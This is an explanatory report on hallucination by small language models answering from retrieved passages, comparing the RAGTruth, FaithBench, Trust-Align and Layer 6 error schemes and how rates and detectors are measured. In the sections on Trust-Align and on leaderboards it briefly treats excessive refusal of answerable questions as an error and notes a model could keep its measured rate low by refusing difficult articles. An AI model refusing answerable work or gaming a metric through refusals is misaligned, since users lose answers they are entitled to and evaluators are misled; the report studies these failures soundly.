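# Hallucination types and frequencies in small language models answering from retrieved documents

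## What counts as a hallucination when a model answers from retrieved documents?

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search step finds passages relevant to a question and a language model writes an answer from them. Developers adopted RAG largely to curb hallucination, the tendency of language models to produce fluent statements that have no basis in fact or in the material provided. Retrieval helps, but a model given the right passage may still contradict it or add details not found in it. *RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu et al., 2024) documents both faults in a collection of nearly 18,000 model-written texts, in which human annotators marked the exact words at fault.

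### From question to answer

When a user asks a RAG system a question, a search component finds the handful of passages in a document store that fit the question best. Many systems search with an embedding model, a small neural network that turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Software then combines the passages, the question and an instruction to answer only from the passages into a prompt, the text that the language model reads before it writes. The model then produces its answer one word or word fragment at a time.

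The question-answering part of RAGTruth follows a simple version of this procedure. Niu and colleagues took questions about daily life from MS MARCO, a public question-answering dataset, and kept three retrieved passages for each. They told every model that its response "should be strictly based on the following 3 passages" and gave it a fixed sentence to return if the passages lacked the answer. One question asked how to prepare for an ultrasound. A retrieved passage recommended having a 3D ultrasound between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy and said the best pictures come between weeks 24 and 30. The model took the passage's range for having the ultrasound, weeks 20 to 32, and gave it as the range for the best pictures, which the annotators marked as a conflict.

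A model answering from retrieved documents can still use what it learned in training. Its parametric knowledge is whatever it can state without a passage, using only its parameters, which are the numbers that training adjusts. The prompt can tell the model to ignore this knowledge, but the model may not follow that instruction.

### Small models and the reasons for running them

Researchers measure a model's size by its number of parameters, but they have not agreed on where "small" ends. The survey *Small Language Models* (2024) covers 100 million to 5 billion parameters, a range meant to suit devices from smartwatches to tablets. *Less Is More* (2026), an account of fitting a model into a mobile game, puts the usual limit at 3 billion. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey of models that operate software tools, sets a range of 1 to 12 billion but includes a few models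 of about 20 billion. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) instead calls a model small if it fits on a common consumer device and responds fast enough to serve one user, which it considers true of most models below 10 billion parameters as of 2025. *Collaborative Language Models for Semantic IoT Data Processing* (Shirali, Ooi and colleagues, 2026) concludes that no universal threshold exists.

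From here on, "small language model" means a model with up to about 8 billion parameters. This includes Llama-2-7B-chat and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the two small models in RAGTruth. An 8-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter needs about 4 gigabytes of memory for its parameters, which many laptops have available.

Cost is one reason to accept a less capable model. The largest models need several high-end graphics processors to answer even a single question, so most users can reach them only by sending data to a remote server. A model of 1 to 3 billion parameters can run on a phone, which also lowers the provider's running costs, as *On-device System of Compositional Multi-tasking in Large Language Models* (2025) points out. Small models can also be fast. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026), a study of extracting relations between entities from text, reports about 120 milliseconds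 per extraction for a 360-million-parameter model on an ordinary processor.

Privacy matters more in RAG than in ordinary chat because the documents are sent with the question. *As We May Search* (2026) lists three points of exposure: the query reveals what the user wants, the retrieved passages reveal the contents of the document store, and the answer may leak either. This particularly concerns clinics, because their notes routinely contain protected health information, and sending them to an outside service requires institutional review, contracts and regulatory compliance, according to *Self-Prompting Small Language Models for Privacy-Sensitive Clinical Information Extraction* (2026). Running the model locally avoids that transfer, but logs, telemetry and a badly secured disk can still expose the data, according to *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier*.

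### Faithfulness and factuality

An answer from retrieved passages can fail on faithfulness, which is agreement with the passages, or on factuality, which is agreement with the world. Because the passages can be wrong, an answer can meet one standard and fail the other.

An invented example shows the difference between the two. A visitor asks, "What should I know before my first visit to Harrow Lane Library?" and the search step returns this passage: "Harrow Lane Library opens at 9 a.m. and closes at 5 p.m. on weekdays. Members may borrow six books at a time." The closing time is out of date, as the library now closes at 6 p.m. The building has a lift but no café. Five models each answer in one sentence.

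| Answer | In the passage | In the world |
|---|---|---|
| "The library opens at 9 a.m. on weekdays." | 9 a.m. | 9 a.m. |
| "Members can borrow ten books at a time." | Six books | Six books |
| "The library has a lift." | No mention | It has a lift |
| "The library has a café." | No mention | It has no café |
| "The library closes at 5 p.m. on weekdays." | 5 p.m. | 6 p.m. |

The opening time is both faithful and factual. The ten-book limit and the café are neither, but the limit contradicts the passage, while the café is only unsupported by it. The lift is factual but also unsupported. The closing time is faithful but false. The language model followed its instruction in giving that time, and a better model that followed the passage would make the same mistake, so correcting it requires a newer document.

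A correct answer can also contradict the passage. A model that had learned the new closing time in training might answer "6 p.m.", for example. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) give a similar case in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*. A model reads that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, but when a user asks for his address, it replies that he is a fictional character with no real one. Summarisation researchers would probably call this a hallucination because the reply contradicts the source, while researchers in open-domain question answering, where there is no source document, would probably call it correct.

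### True statements that the passages do not contain

The contested case is a statement that the retrieved passage neither supports nor contradicts. Niu and colleagues count such statements as hallucinations. Their examples include naming a local officer who is not named in the source and claiming without any basis that a restaurant takes credit cards. They reason that language models make errors relatively often when they supply detailed facts, partly because their knowledge can be out of date, and that RAG applications therefore usually instruct the model not to state facts that the references do not support. A further argument for this strict rule is that readers cannot tell a true addition from a false one, since both are worded with equal confidence and neither can be checked against the passage.

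Niu and colleagues gave these spans (marked stretches of words) an additional label, "implicit_true", so that users who consider true additions harmless can filter them out. Filtering matters most in question answering, where it removes 251 of the 1,010 hallucinated spans for Llama-2-7B-chat and 164 of 594 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, roughly a quarter in each case. In news summarisation it removes less than a tenth for either model. The ranking of the six models by number of hallucinated spans in question answering is the same with or without filtering. The share of answers with at least one hallucination need not fall by a quarter, because an answer may contain both labelled and unlabelled spans. Niu and colleagues also say only that the labelled information "may be truthful", not that it has been verified.

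The case for tolerating true additions comes from research on summarisation. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that much of the content that could not be inferred from the source was true, and argued that it can give readers useful background. They built a detector that separates true additions from false ones by comparing the probability a general pretrained model assigns to a name with the probability a fine-tuned model assigns to it. Using the detector's output as a training reward made summaries more factual without making them copy more from the source. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) also acknowledges that true additions could improve a summary, but notes that little work had tried to evaluate them. Such additions are often harmless. Alansari and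 Luqman (2025), in *Large Language Models Hallucination*, give the example of a model that correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and then adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797, a date absent from the reference text.

*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) reports hallucinations in more than 70 percent of the single-sentence summaries it examined, and most of them were neither faithful nor factual. The looser rule, which accepts true additions, would therefore have excused only a minority. Those summarisers are old, and the models in RAGTruth date from 2023, so neither proportion describes a current system. Whatever the system's age, the looser rule requires someone to check each addition against outside sources, whereas the strict rule requires only the passages. When the prompt tells a model to use only the passages, the strict rule also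 measures whether it did so. The strict rule is the better default for RAG, with true additions recorded separately, as Niu and colleagues did.

Liu and colleagues take a third position, in which an evaluator must first specify a reference (what counts as true), a view (which part of the reference is available to the model) and a conflict policy (which source takes precedence when two disagree). Each claim in an answer is then true, false or unknown, and the answer contains a hallucination only if at least one claim is false. Their RAG example concerns Freedonia, a country in a Marx Brothers film. The retrieved document explains that Freedonia is fictional and has no real capital. The model names a capital, places it on the east coast and adds a population of two million. The first two claims are false, but the population claim is unknown. The strict rule would also count it as a hallucination.

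### What the disagreement does to reported rates

According to Liu and colleagues, researchers in machine translation first applied the word "hallucination" to translations unrelated to the source sentence. Summarisation researchers widened it to any content that the source did not support, and many later authors used it for factual errors, regardless of the source.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, examined how researchers define hallucination. They collected all 91 text-based papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences between 2021 and 2025, and assigned each paper one definition. Of these, 32 (35 percent) define a hallucination as a confident error, 36 as any factual error, whether or not it is stated confidently, 19 as output that is unfaithful to a supplied source, and 4 as inconsistency within a single response. Kim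 and colleagues favour the confident-error definition because a confident wrong answer gives the reader no warning to check it, unlike one that admits doubt. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination should be distinguished from uncertainty, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

The 35 percent figure does not show that the remaining papers are careless. RAGTruth is among the 19 in the unfaithful group, where a study of answers from documents belongs. The title filter probably undercounts that group because it misses papers that use words such as "faithfulness" instead of "hallucination". Giving each paper a single label also hides mixed definitions. The audit does establish that a published "hallucination rate" has no default meaning, even at the leading conferences.

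The library answers show how comparing hallucination rates can mislead. Under the strict source rule, three of the five answers are hallucinations: the ten books, the lift and the café. If only factual errors count, the three are the ten books, the café and the 5 p.m. closing time. Studies using either rule would report 60 percent, but a change that made the model stick more closely to its passages could remove the lift claim and leave the closing time untouched, improving only the first rate. Studies that both count unsupported content can also differ in the reference they use. *Halluverse-M^3* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, defines hallucination relative to a human-verified reference answer or summary. Read literally, that definition would penalise a detail that appears in the retrieved passage but not in the reference answer.

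Hallucination counts also vary with how they treat hedged answers. Kim and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on trivia and factual questions without documents, so their error rates do not carry over to RAG, but the effect of hedging on their results is relevant to any count. They asked each question in many wordings and under several instructions. They did not count a question as a hallucination if no version produced a correct answer and at least one produced an admission of doubt. At first, 98 percent of the questions that the models had answered wrongly counted as hallucinations. When the researchers added one instruction inviting the models to say "I don't know" if uncertain, the figure fell to 68 percent, although the models' original answers to those questions were still wrong.

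## What kinds of error are distinguished?

Most classifications of hallucination first separate content that conflicts with the retrieved passages from content that neither appears in them nor follows from them. This report calls the first kind a "contradiction", like the ten-book limit in the library example, and the second an "unsupported addition", like the café.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

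Many researchers call a contradiction an intrinsic hallucination and an unsupported addition an extrinsic one. The terms go back to *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, in which researchers at Google instead sorted hallucinations by where the information came from. In that paper, an intrinsic hallucination misuses material from the document, while an extrinsic one adds material that the document does not contain. The paper does not count paraphrases, or anything a reader could infer from the document, as hallucinations.

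One news article in the study reports that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London. It names Labour's Sadiq Khan as his likely rival and Boris Johnson as the current mayor. One summariser called Khan a "former London mayor", which the researchers classed as intrinsic because the model had built the phrase from people and offices in the article. Another wrote "Nigel Goldsmith", which they classed as extrinsic because no Nigel appears in the article. A third dated the election to 2016, which they also classed as extrinsic even though it was true.

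An intrinsic hallucination could also be true. If an article mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them, a journalist who writes "President Obama" has combined two parts of the article into a statement that isn't in it.

By 2022 the definition had shifted. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* defines an intrinsic hallucination as output that contradicts the source and an extrinsic one as output that the source can neither support nor contradict. If the source says the first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2019, a summary that says 2021 contains an intrinsic hallucination. If the summary also mentions Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the source does not, that sentence is extrinsic. The "former London mayor" error becomes extrinsic under this definition because the article does not contradict the claim that Khan had held the office.

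Two later surveys changed the definition of "extrinsic" again. Huang (2023), in *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models*, uses it only for output that cannot be verified against either the source or an external knowledge base. By this definition, the claim about the library's lift would not be extrinsic if a public directory listed the lift. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) adds that extrinsic text is inconsistent with the training data, which most users cannot check because developers seldom publish that data. Alansari and Luqman (2025) kept the 2022 definition.

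For answers from retrieved documents, the 2022 version is the most practical because an annotator can compare an answer with a passage but cannot see where the model got its words. The original version has the advantage of pointing towards a cause. The Google researchers suspected that intrinsic errors arose when a model represented the document poorly, and extrinsic errors when the part that writes the output behaved like a general text generator.

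### RAGTruth's four types

Niu and colleagues call a contradiction a "conflict" and an unsupported addition "baseless information". They divide each into evident and subtle cases.

An evident conflict directly contradicts the source and is easy to check, such as a wrong number or a misspelt name. In one example, a news report said that about 500 of the most seriously injured people had gone to Kathmandu for treatment, "the majority by road", but the model wrote that a team had airlifted them.

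A subtle conflict is a change of wording that alters the source's meaning and takes more understanding to notice. One source described a section of trademark law that lets the government refuse to protect a mark that is "immoral", "scandalous" or "disparaging". The model replaced "disparaging" with "disqualified".

Evident baseless information is a fabricated or hypothetical detail that the source does not support. For example, a restaurant's record stated that it offered takeaway, and the model wrote that customers could enjoy takeaway and delivery.

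Subtle baseless information adds inferred details, insights or sentiments to the source, including assumptions based on what is usual. For example, a recipe called for stirring onions into mashed potatoes, and the model wrote that the onions should be cooked. They probably should be, but the recipe doesn't specify that.

The line between evident and subtle is hard to apply to additions. In another example that Niu and colleagues class as subtle, a model claimed that a restaurant's happy hour runs daily from 4 p.m. to 7 p.m., when the source was a review that said only "Amazing happy hour and great people." Those times are invented, like the delivery service, and a customer could act on them. The researchers' prompts for automatic detectors omit the distinction and cover only conflicts and baseless information. The prompts also define baseless information as content that is neither supported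 by the source nor inferred from it, whereas the annotators' definition includes inferred details. A detector that followed its prompt could therefore accept the cooked onions that an annotator had marked.

Niu and colleagues also adopted a convention for inferences from missing data. Some fields in their business records hold the value "null", meaning the information is missing, but models sometimes treat it as "no". The annotators marked the resulting statements as evident baseless information and labeled them "due_to_null" so that users could filter them out.

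### Benign and questionable cases

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of summaries by ten language models, classifies a hallucination as benign if it is clearly absent from the passage but world knowledge, common sense or reasoning supports it well enough for a reader to accept or welcome it. For example, one passage reported that 23 percent of students at the University of Mississippi were minorities and that its international students came from 90 nations. The summary described the student body as diverse, which the passage did not state but which is a reasonable inference.

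A case is questionable if people may disagree about whether it is a hallucination, such as describing a delay of 2 hours 45 minutes as "almost 3 hours". Bao and colleagues class everything else as unwanted and divide it into intrinsic and extrinsic errors. An intrinsic error contradicts all or part of the passage, including by combining its facts wrongly, as when a model gives koi the weight that the passage gave for goldfish. An extrinsic error must be unsupported by the passage, impossible to infer from it, and not factual, so a true addition does not count.

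These judgments are difficult to make consistently. One summary called *Finding Dory* a film when the passage named only its directors and screenwriters, and the annotators marked this as benign. Another passage gave the number of "cases" confirmed by 22 February 2020 in all provinces of China and more than two dozen other countries. When the summary referred to cases of "the disease", the annotators marked it as unwanted and extrinsic, although most readers would make that inference just as easily.

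Bao and colleagues measured agreement between annotators with Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha was 0.679 when summaries were classed as either acceptable (including benign cases) or unwanted, and 0.58 when "questionable" was added as a third category. The benchmark deliberately concentrates on summaries that automatic detectors disagreed about, so borderline cases should be less common in ordinary output.

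### Errors of the whole response

Niu and colleagues and Bao and colleagues both label spans of text, so some failures go unlabeled. For example, a model that refused every question would be useless but would produce no hallucinated spans.

Song, Sim and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Enhancing Trustworthiness of LLMs in RAG through Grounded Attributions*, classify the response as a whole, together with its citations. Their training method, Trust-Align, is meant for models that cite a numbered document after each statement and refuse when the documents are insufficient. They treat a question as answerable if the retrieved documents support at least one claim in the reference answer. They then distinguish five types of error:

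- Over-responsiveness, or over-answering, is giving an answer when the model should have refused.
- Excessive refusal, or over-refusal, is declining to answer an answerable question.
- An inaccurate answer fails to cover the claims in the reference answer.
- Improper citation means that the cited documents do not support the statement.
- Overcitation means that the model has added redundant citations.

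Song and colleagues call all five types of error hallucinations, which is a broad use of the word. A refusal such as "I couldn't find an answer" may be wrong about the search results, but it contains no false claim about the subject. Their definition of an inaccurate answer is also unusual, because an answer can count as inaccurate for leaving something out even if every sentence in it is true. Their correctness score counts only the expected claims, so an extra false sentence does not lower it. That sentence counts as an error only if it cites a document that does not support it.

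*HAD* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) separates these cases more clearly. Its 11 types, devised to train hallucination detectors for many writing tasks, include contradiction of the input, baseless information and information omission. Baseless information counts as an error only in tasks that require strict adherence to the supplied text, and omission only in tasks that require a complete account of it. Answering from retrieved documents normally requires strict adherence, but whether it requires a complete account depends on the question. For example, a visitor who asks when the library opens does not need to know the borrowing limit.

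### Where in the system the error began

None of these schemes establishes whether the language model caused an error. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) does so with a taxonomy, developed at the Toronto company Layer 6 AI, that assigns each of 16 error types to one of four stages. Chunking cuts documents into passages short enough to search, retrieval searches them, reranking uses a second model to reorder the results and discard the weakest, and generation writes the answer.

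Errors can arise when software splits a document into passages, before the model reads them. One document said that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform in April 2019, but the software cut the text just after that sentence. The passage the model received mentioned only "this user-friendly platform", and the model replied that the platform was not specified. Leung and colleagues call this overchunking. The model behaved correctly under Song and colleagues' rule, because the text it received did not contain the answer.

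Eight of the 16 types are generation errors. Abstention failure, which is close to over-responsiveness, is answering when the model should have declined. Fabricated content is unsupported material in the answer to an answerable question, and parametric overreliance is using knowledge stored in the model's parameters instead of the documents. The other five are incomplete answers, misinterpretation of the text, true statements that don't address the question, events in the wrong order and numerical errors. Leung and colleagues allow one answer to be assigned several types.

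Leung and colleagues annotated errors by hand and assigned each one to the earliest stage that had gone wrong, because early faults cause later ones. This is sensible for debugging a system, but it can hide a weakness in the model. For example, their system was asked which stock exchange a company called Retail Emporium traded on, and it answered "The New York Stock Exchange", although this was not in the documents. They assigned the error to reranking because the reranker had given high ranks to irrelevant passages that mentioned New York. A model that was better at refusing to answer might have avoided the mistake with the same passages.

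### How the schemes correspond

The table matches the papers' categories by what went wrong. The matches are approximate because Niu et al. and Bao et al. label spans of text, while Song et al. and Leung et al. judge whole responses.

| What went wrong | RAGTruth | FaithBench | Trust-Align | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer contradicts the passages | Evident or subtle conflict | Unwanted, intrinsic | Inaccurate answer if an expected claim is lost; improper citation | Misinterpretation, chronological inconsistency or numerical error |
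| The answer adds something unsupported and false | Evident or subtle baseless information | Unwanted, extrinsic | Improper citation | Fabricated content |
| The answer adds something unsupported but true | Baseless information, with the label "implicit_true" | Benign | Improper citation | Parametric overreliance |
| The model answers when the documents hold no answer | No separate type; unsupported spans are baseless information | No separate type | Over-responsiveness | Abstention failure, or an error at an earlier stage |
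| The model refuses when the documents hold the answer | None | None | Excessive refusal | No separate type |
| The answer omits something that it needed | None | None | Inaccurate answer | Incomplete answer |
| A citation is redundant | None | None | Overcitation | None |
| The necessary text never reached the model | None | None | None; refusal is correct | Chunking, retrieval or reranking error |

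### One answer, several labels

Inferences stated as fact show the differences most clearly. The library passage gives opening hours for weekdays only. Suppose a visitor asks about Saturdays and the model replies, "The library is closed on Saturdays." This is a fair guess, but many libraries keep separate weekend hours, and the passage does not rule that out.

An annotator using the original summarisation scheme would find no error if they thought the closure followed from the passage. Otherwise, they would probably call the error intrinsic, because the model based the claim on the weekday hours. Under the 2022 definition, the same sentence is extrinsic because the passage neither supports nor contradicts it.

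Niu and colleagues would class the claim that the library is closed on Saturdays as subtle baseless information, possibly with the "implicit_true" label. If the source had been a business record with a null value for Saturday, their convention would have made the claim evident baseless information instead. Bao and colleagues could call it benign, as in the diverse student body example, or questionable if annotators disagreed. If the library did open on Saturdays, the natural label would be "unwanted".

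Under Song and colleagues' rules, the answer is over-responsive because the passage does not support any claim about Saturdays. If the model cited the passage, the citation would also be improper, so one sentence would contain two errors. Leung and colleagues describe a similar real case, in which their system retrieved information about a company's activities in 2018 but nothing about fundraising, then answered that the company had raised no funds that December. They called this an abstention failure. That label would apply to the library example only if no document in the store gave the Saturday hours. If one did and the search missed it, the error would be a retrieval error.

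The result can also depend on who applies the labels. Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues (2026), in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors*, asked scientists to assess answers about their own papers. In one answer about tests of a microphone array, a model developer and the scientist both noted missing detail, but only the scientist noticed an error in the order of the tests. A training example based on the developer's label would include more detail but might still give the tests in the wrong order.

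### Which distinctions matter for repair

Distinguishing between kinds of error helps a developer fix them if it changes what the developer does next. A developer who trains the model itself needs different training examples for each of three kinds of failure.

To teach a model to avoid wrong numbers, the training data should include a passage with the right number and two answers that differ only in that number. For example, the good answer might give six books and the bad one ten, so that the model learns to reproduce the number in the passage. The same approach suits wrong names and dates. It makes little difference here whether the conflict with the passage is evident or subtle, a distinction more useful for deciding which errors are most serious.

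When the error is an outside fact, the good answer in the example needs to leave that fact out. Under the strict rule, this applies even if the fact is true, as with the library's lift. Correcting the fact is not a suitable fix because the passage may contain nothing to replace it with. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (2021) describes a method that replaced unsupported names in summaries with names from the source. A wrong replacement turned an unsupported addition into a contradiction, and in some cases the source contained no correct replacement. A developer who welcomes true additions would need FaithBench's benign category or the "implicit_true" label to keep them out of the bad examples.

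Correcting a failure to refuse requires a different kind of prompt, one whose passages lack the answer, paired with a response that declines to give one. These examples need to be mixed with answerable questions, preferably with similar passages, because a model trained only on refusals could learn to refuse everything. Span labels help little with this error. If an annotator marks "closed on Saturdays" as baseless and a developer deletes the phrase, the response contains neither an answer nor a refusal. The annotation therefore has to record whether the documents could answer the question, as well as what was wrong with the response.

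Training the language model is unlikely to be the best remedy when it never received the necessary text. Leung and colleagues worked on the earlier stages of their system, changing how the software split documents and passing more text to the model, without training the model itself. On the English questions, wrong answers fell from 832 to 534, but errors that their automatic classifier attributed to generation rose from 272 to 288.

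The classifier is too unreliable to decide by itself which errors should become training examples. It agreed with human annotators on the stage where the error began in 57.8 percent of 377 confirmed errors, and its accuracy on the specific type was 40.3 percent. Of the 122 errors it attributed to generation, the annotators had traced 60 to an earlier stage. Using all 122 as examples of bad answers would train the model partly on faults that began in the search.

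## How is the hallucination rate measured, and how far can the measurement be trusted?

A hallucination rate is the number of items judged hallucinated divided by the number of items examined. Published rates differ in what they count as an item and in who or what judges them. Either can change the rate by more than the gap between two models.

### What to count

RAGTruth reports hallucinations by answer, by span and by length, and these measures can give different comparisons of the same models. For question answering, Niu and colleagues collected 989 answers from each model. Llama-2-7B-chat produced 1,010 hallucinated spans and Mistral-7B-Instruct produced 594. At least one hallucinated span appeared in 52 percent of the Llama answers and 38 percent of the Mistral answers. But both models had 0.59 hallucinated spans per hundred words, a measure the researchers call hallucination density.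 The results differ because the Llama answers were longer. The published figures imply that they averaged about 170 words and the Mistral answers about 100, so each Llama answer had more text that could contain a mistake.

Both figures are valid. Someone who has to discard an answer if any part of it is false needs the rate per answer. A developer who wants to know how often a model makes errors, regardless of answer length, needs a rate per claim or per hundred words.

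Rates per claim depend on how an answer is divided into claims. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) splits answers using fixed rules, which produced the claim "She was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison." The source supports the 15 years but not the date, so this counts as one error out of one claim, but would be one out of two if the sentence were split. Splitting the same text more finely therefore tends to lower the reported rate. Rates per sentence have a similar problem, since a long sentence with one wrong date counts as much as a short one that is wrong throughout. Span counts depend on the annotator, because one person may mark a faulty phrase once where another marks two words in it separately.

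A simple formula connects the rate per claim with the rate per answer. Suppose that a fraction c of claims are wrong, and that each is wrong independently of the others. An answer with M claims is then free of errors with probability (1 − c)^M, so the share of answers with at least one error is:

1 − (1 − c)^M

If 5 percent of claims are wrong and each answer has eight claims, about 34 percent of answers contain an error. With three claims per answer the figure is 14 percent, and with twenty it is 64 percent. A study that counts wrong claims could therefore report 5 percent, and one that counts answers with errors 34 percent, for the same answers.

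Errors tend to collect in the same answers because some answers are longer and some questions are harder. The formula treats errors as independent, so it overstates the share of faulty answers. If Llama-2-7B-chat's 1,010 hallucinated spans had fallen at random across its 989 answers, about 64 percent of the answers would have contained at least one, but the annotators found at least one in only 52 percent. The formula is therefore safer for explaining why two published rates differ than for converting one into the other.

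### Which answers belong in the denominator

Suppose two models each receive 100 questions. The first answers all of them and hallucinates in 10 answers. The second refuses 40 questions and hallucinates in 6 of its 60 answers. Both models hallucinate in 10 percent of the answers they give. If the rate is calculated over all 100 questions instead, it stays at 10 percent for the first model but falls to 6 percent for the second, which looks better partly because it left 40 questions unanswered.

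Vectara, a company that sells RAG software, runs a public leaderboard of hallucination rates in summarisation. It calculates each model's rate only from the articles the model summarised, and also publishes the share summarised, called the answer rate. The company notes that a model could otherwise keep its hallucination rate low by refusing difficult articles. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) describes this leaderboard and introduces another, which counts a response as hallucinated if it fails to summarise the article in any meaningful way. A refusal that Vectara excludes from its hallucination rate could therefore raise the rate on the newer leaderboard.

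The choice of source texts also affects the rate. For their leaderboard, Tamber and colleagues removed any RAGTruth source on which none of the original six models had hallucinated. This saves effort on easy sources, but the resulting rates are probably higher than a random sample of RAGTruth sources would give.

Pooling different tasks can also mislead. Across RAGTruth, 43 percent of responses contain a hallucination, but the rate is 29 percent for question answering and 69 percent for descriptions of businesses written from structured records. The overall rate is therefore a poor estimate for either task.

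### Human annotation

Researchers check automatic methods against human annotation, and for RAG they often use RAGTruth. Furumai, Haruta and colleagues (*CORTEX*, 2026) say they know of no other public RAG benchmark in which people marked hallucinated spans finely enough to test detection word by word.

Niu and colleagues assembled 2,965 source texts: 989 questions with their passages, 1,033 business records and 943 news articles. Six models each wrote one response to every source, for a total of 17,790 responses. The models were GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the chat versions of Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. The team hired annotators through a professional vendor at $25 an hour and required them to have a degree in English, communications or a related field. Each annotation page showed a source and all six responses to it.

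Two annotators labeled each response independently. They agreed on 91.8 percent of responses and 78.8 percent of text spans. Responses on which they differed considerably went through a third review.

The 91.8 percent agreement includes cases where the annotators agreed by chance. If each annotator had marked the final share of responses, 43 percent, as hallucinated, chance alone would have produced about 51 percent agreement. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators would then score about 0.83. That is good for this kind of work, and higher than the 0.679 for FaithBench's deliberately difficult cases. RAGTruth's everyday questions and short sets of passages were fairly easy to check, and annotators would probably disagree more about answers based on a contract or a technical manual.

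The lower agreement on spans matters for an error profile, which depends on what was wrong as well as on whether anything was. Annotators also disagreed on 8 percent of whole responses, while the best model in RAGTruth hallucinated in only about 5 percent of its answers to questions. Many of the disagreements probably concerned weaker models, and the third review will have settled some. Even so, a difference of one or two percentage points between good models is smaller than the disagreement between annotators.

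### Why exact match does not measure hallucination

Question-answering benchmarks often use exact match, which is faster and cheaper than human annotation. It counts an answer as correct only if it is the same string as a reference answer, usually ignoring differences in capitalization and punctuation. The score therefore measures whether an answer agrees with the reference, not whether it agrees with the retrieved passages.

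In the library example, the passage gives an outdated closing time of 5 p.m., and the reference answer is the true time, 6 p.m. A model that faithfully repeats the passage gets no credit, while one that ignores it and recalls the true time from training gets full credit, although its answer contradicts the document. A refusal also gets no credit, even though it makes no claim about the library. Neither does "six in the evening", which is correct but worded differently. Some benchmarks use a looser rule that accepts any answer containing the reference string. Under that rule, "It closes at 6 p.m., and the café stays open until 7" counts as correct even though the model invented the café.

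Subtracting accuracy from 100 percent therefore mixes hallucinations with refusals, outdated documents and unexpected wording, and it misses hallucinations that sit next to a correct answer. Measuring word overlap instead of exact matches does not solve the problem. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) compared human judgments with ROUGE, a score for the overlap between an answer and a reference. ROUGE had high recall but extremely low precision, so it caught most hallucinations but also raised many false alarms. When the researchers replaced ROUGE with measures closer to human judgment, such as an LLM judge, the measured performance of some established hallucination detectors fell by up to 45.9 percent. They also found that simple rules using only the length of a response could rival complex detectors. This fits the formula above, in which a longer answer is more likely to contain an error.

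### How automatic detectors work

A detector takes the source and the answer and labels the answer, or some part of it, as hallucinated or clean. Researchers describe its accuracy with several measures. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of hallucinated items that it flags. Specificity is the share of clean items that it passes. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, so random guessing scores 50 percent. Precision is the share of flagged items that are hallucinated, and the F1 score combines precision with recall.

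#### Entailment models and HHEM

An entailment model estimates whether one text follows from another. To check an answer, software pairs passages with sentences or claims from the answer, has the model score each pair, and combines the scores. An early system, SummaC, compared documents and summaries sentence by sentence. AlignScore works with longer chunks. Because few human-labelled examples were available, MiniCheck was trained partly on hallucinations that GPT-4 was asked to write.

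Tamber and colleagues tested hallucination detectors on summaries that people had labelled. On RAGTruth's summaries, the larger AlignScore model reached a balanced accuracy of 52.8 percent when it judged each summary whole, and 67.9 percent when another language model first split the summary into claims. The 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck did better on whole summaries, with 79.4 percent against 73.3 percent for claims. Splitting therefore does not always improve accuracy, and a detector's measured accuracy applies only to the unit tested, whether whole summaries or separate claims.

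Vectara's leaderboard detects hallucinations with the Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model (HHEM). HHEM takes an article and a model's summary of it, and returns a score between 0 and 1. Vectara counts any summary that scores below 0.5 as hallucinated and reports the percentage of such summaries. The current leaderboard uses more than 7,700 articles, some as long as 32,000 tokens (words or word fragments).

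The open version, HHEM-2.1-Open, has 110 million parameters. On RAGTruth, its balanced accuracy was 64.4 percent when judging whole summaries and 67.7 percent when judging them claim by claim, even though its developers had used RAGTruth's training set. On whole summaries from FaithBench, it scored 52.6 percent, little better than chance. The FaithBench score exaggerates its weakness, because the benchmark's articles were chosen based on disagreements among detectors that included HHEM. The current leaderboard uses a commercial version of HHEM, and Vectara's account of the leaderboard gives no accuracy figure for that version.

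#### LLM judges

An LLM judge is a general language model prompted with the source, the answer and instructions for finding unsupported content. Depending on the prompt, it may give a verdict on each claim in a list, or reason in writing before giving a single verdict on the whole answer.

Larger models are better at judging whether an answer contains hallucinations. In Tamber and colleagues' tests on RAGTruth's summaries, GPT-4o reached a balanced accuracy of 85.1 percent when prompted to write out its reasoning, while Llama 3.1 8B reached 63.7 percent with the same prompt. A developer who can run only a small model should therefore be wary of using it, without further training, to judge its own answers or those of another small model.

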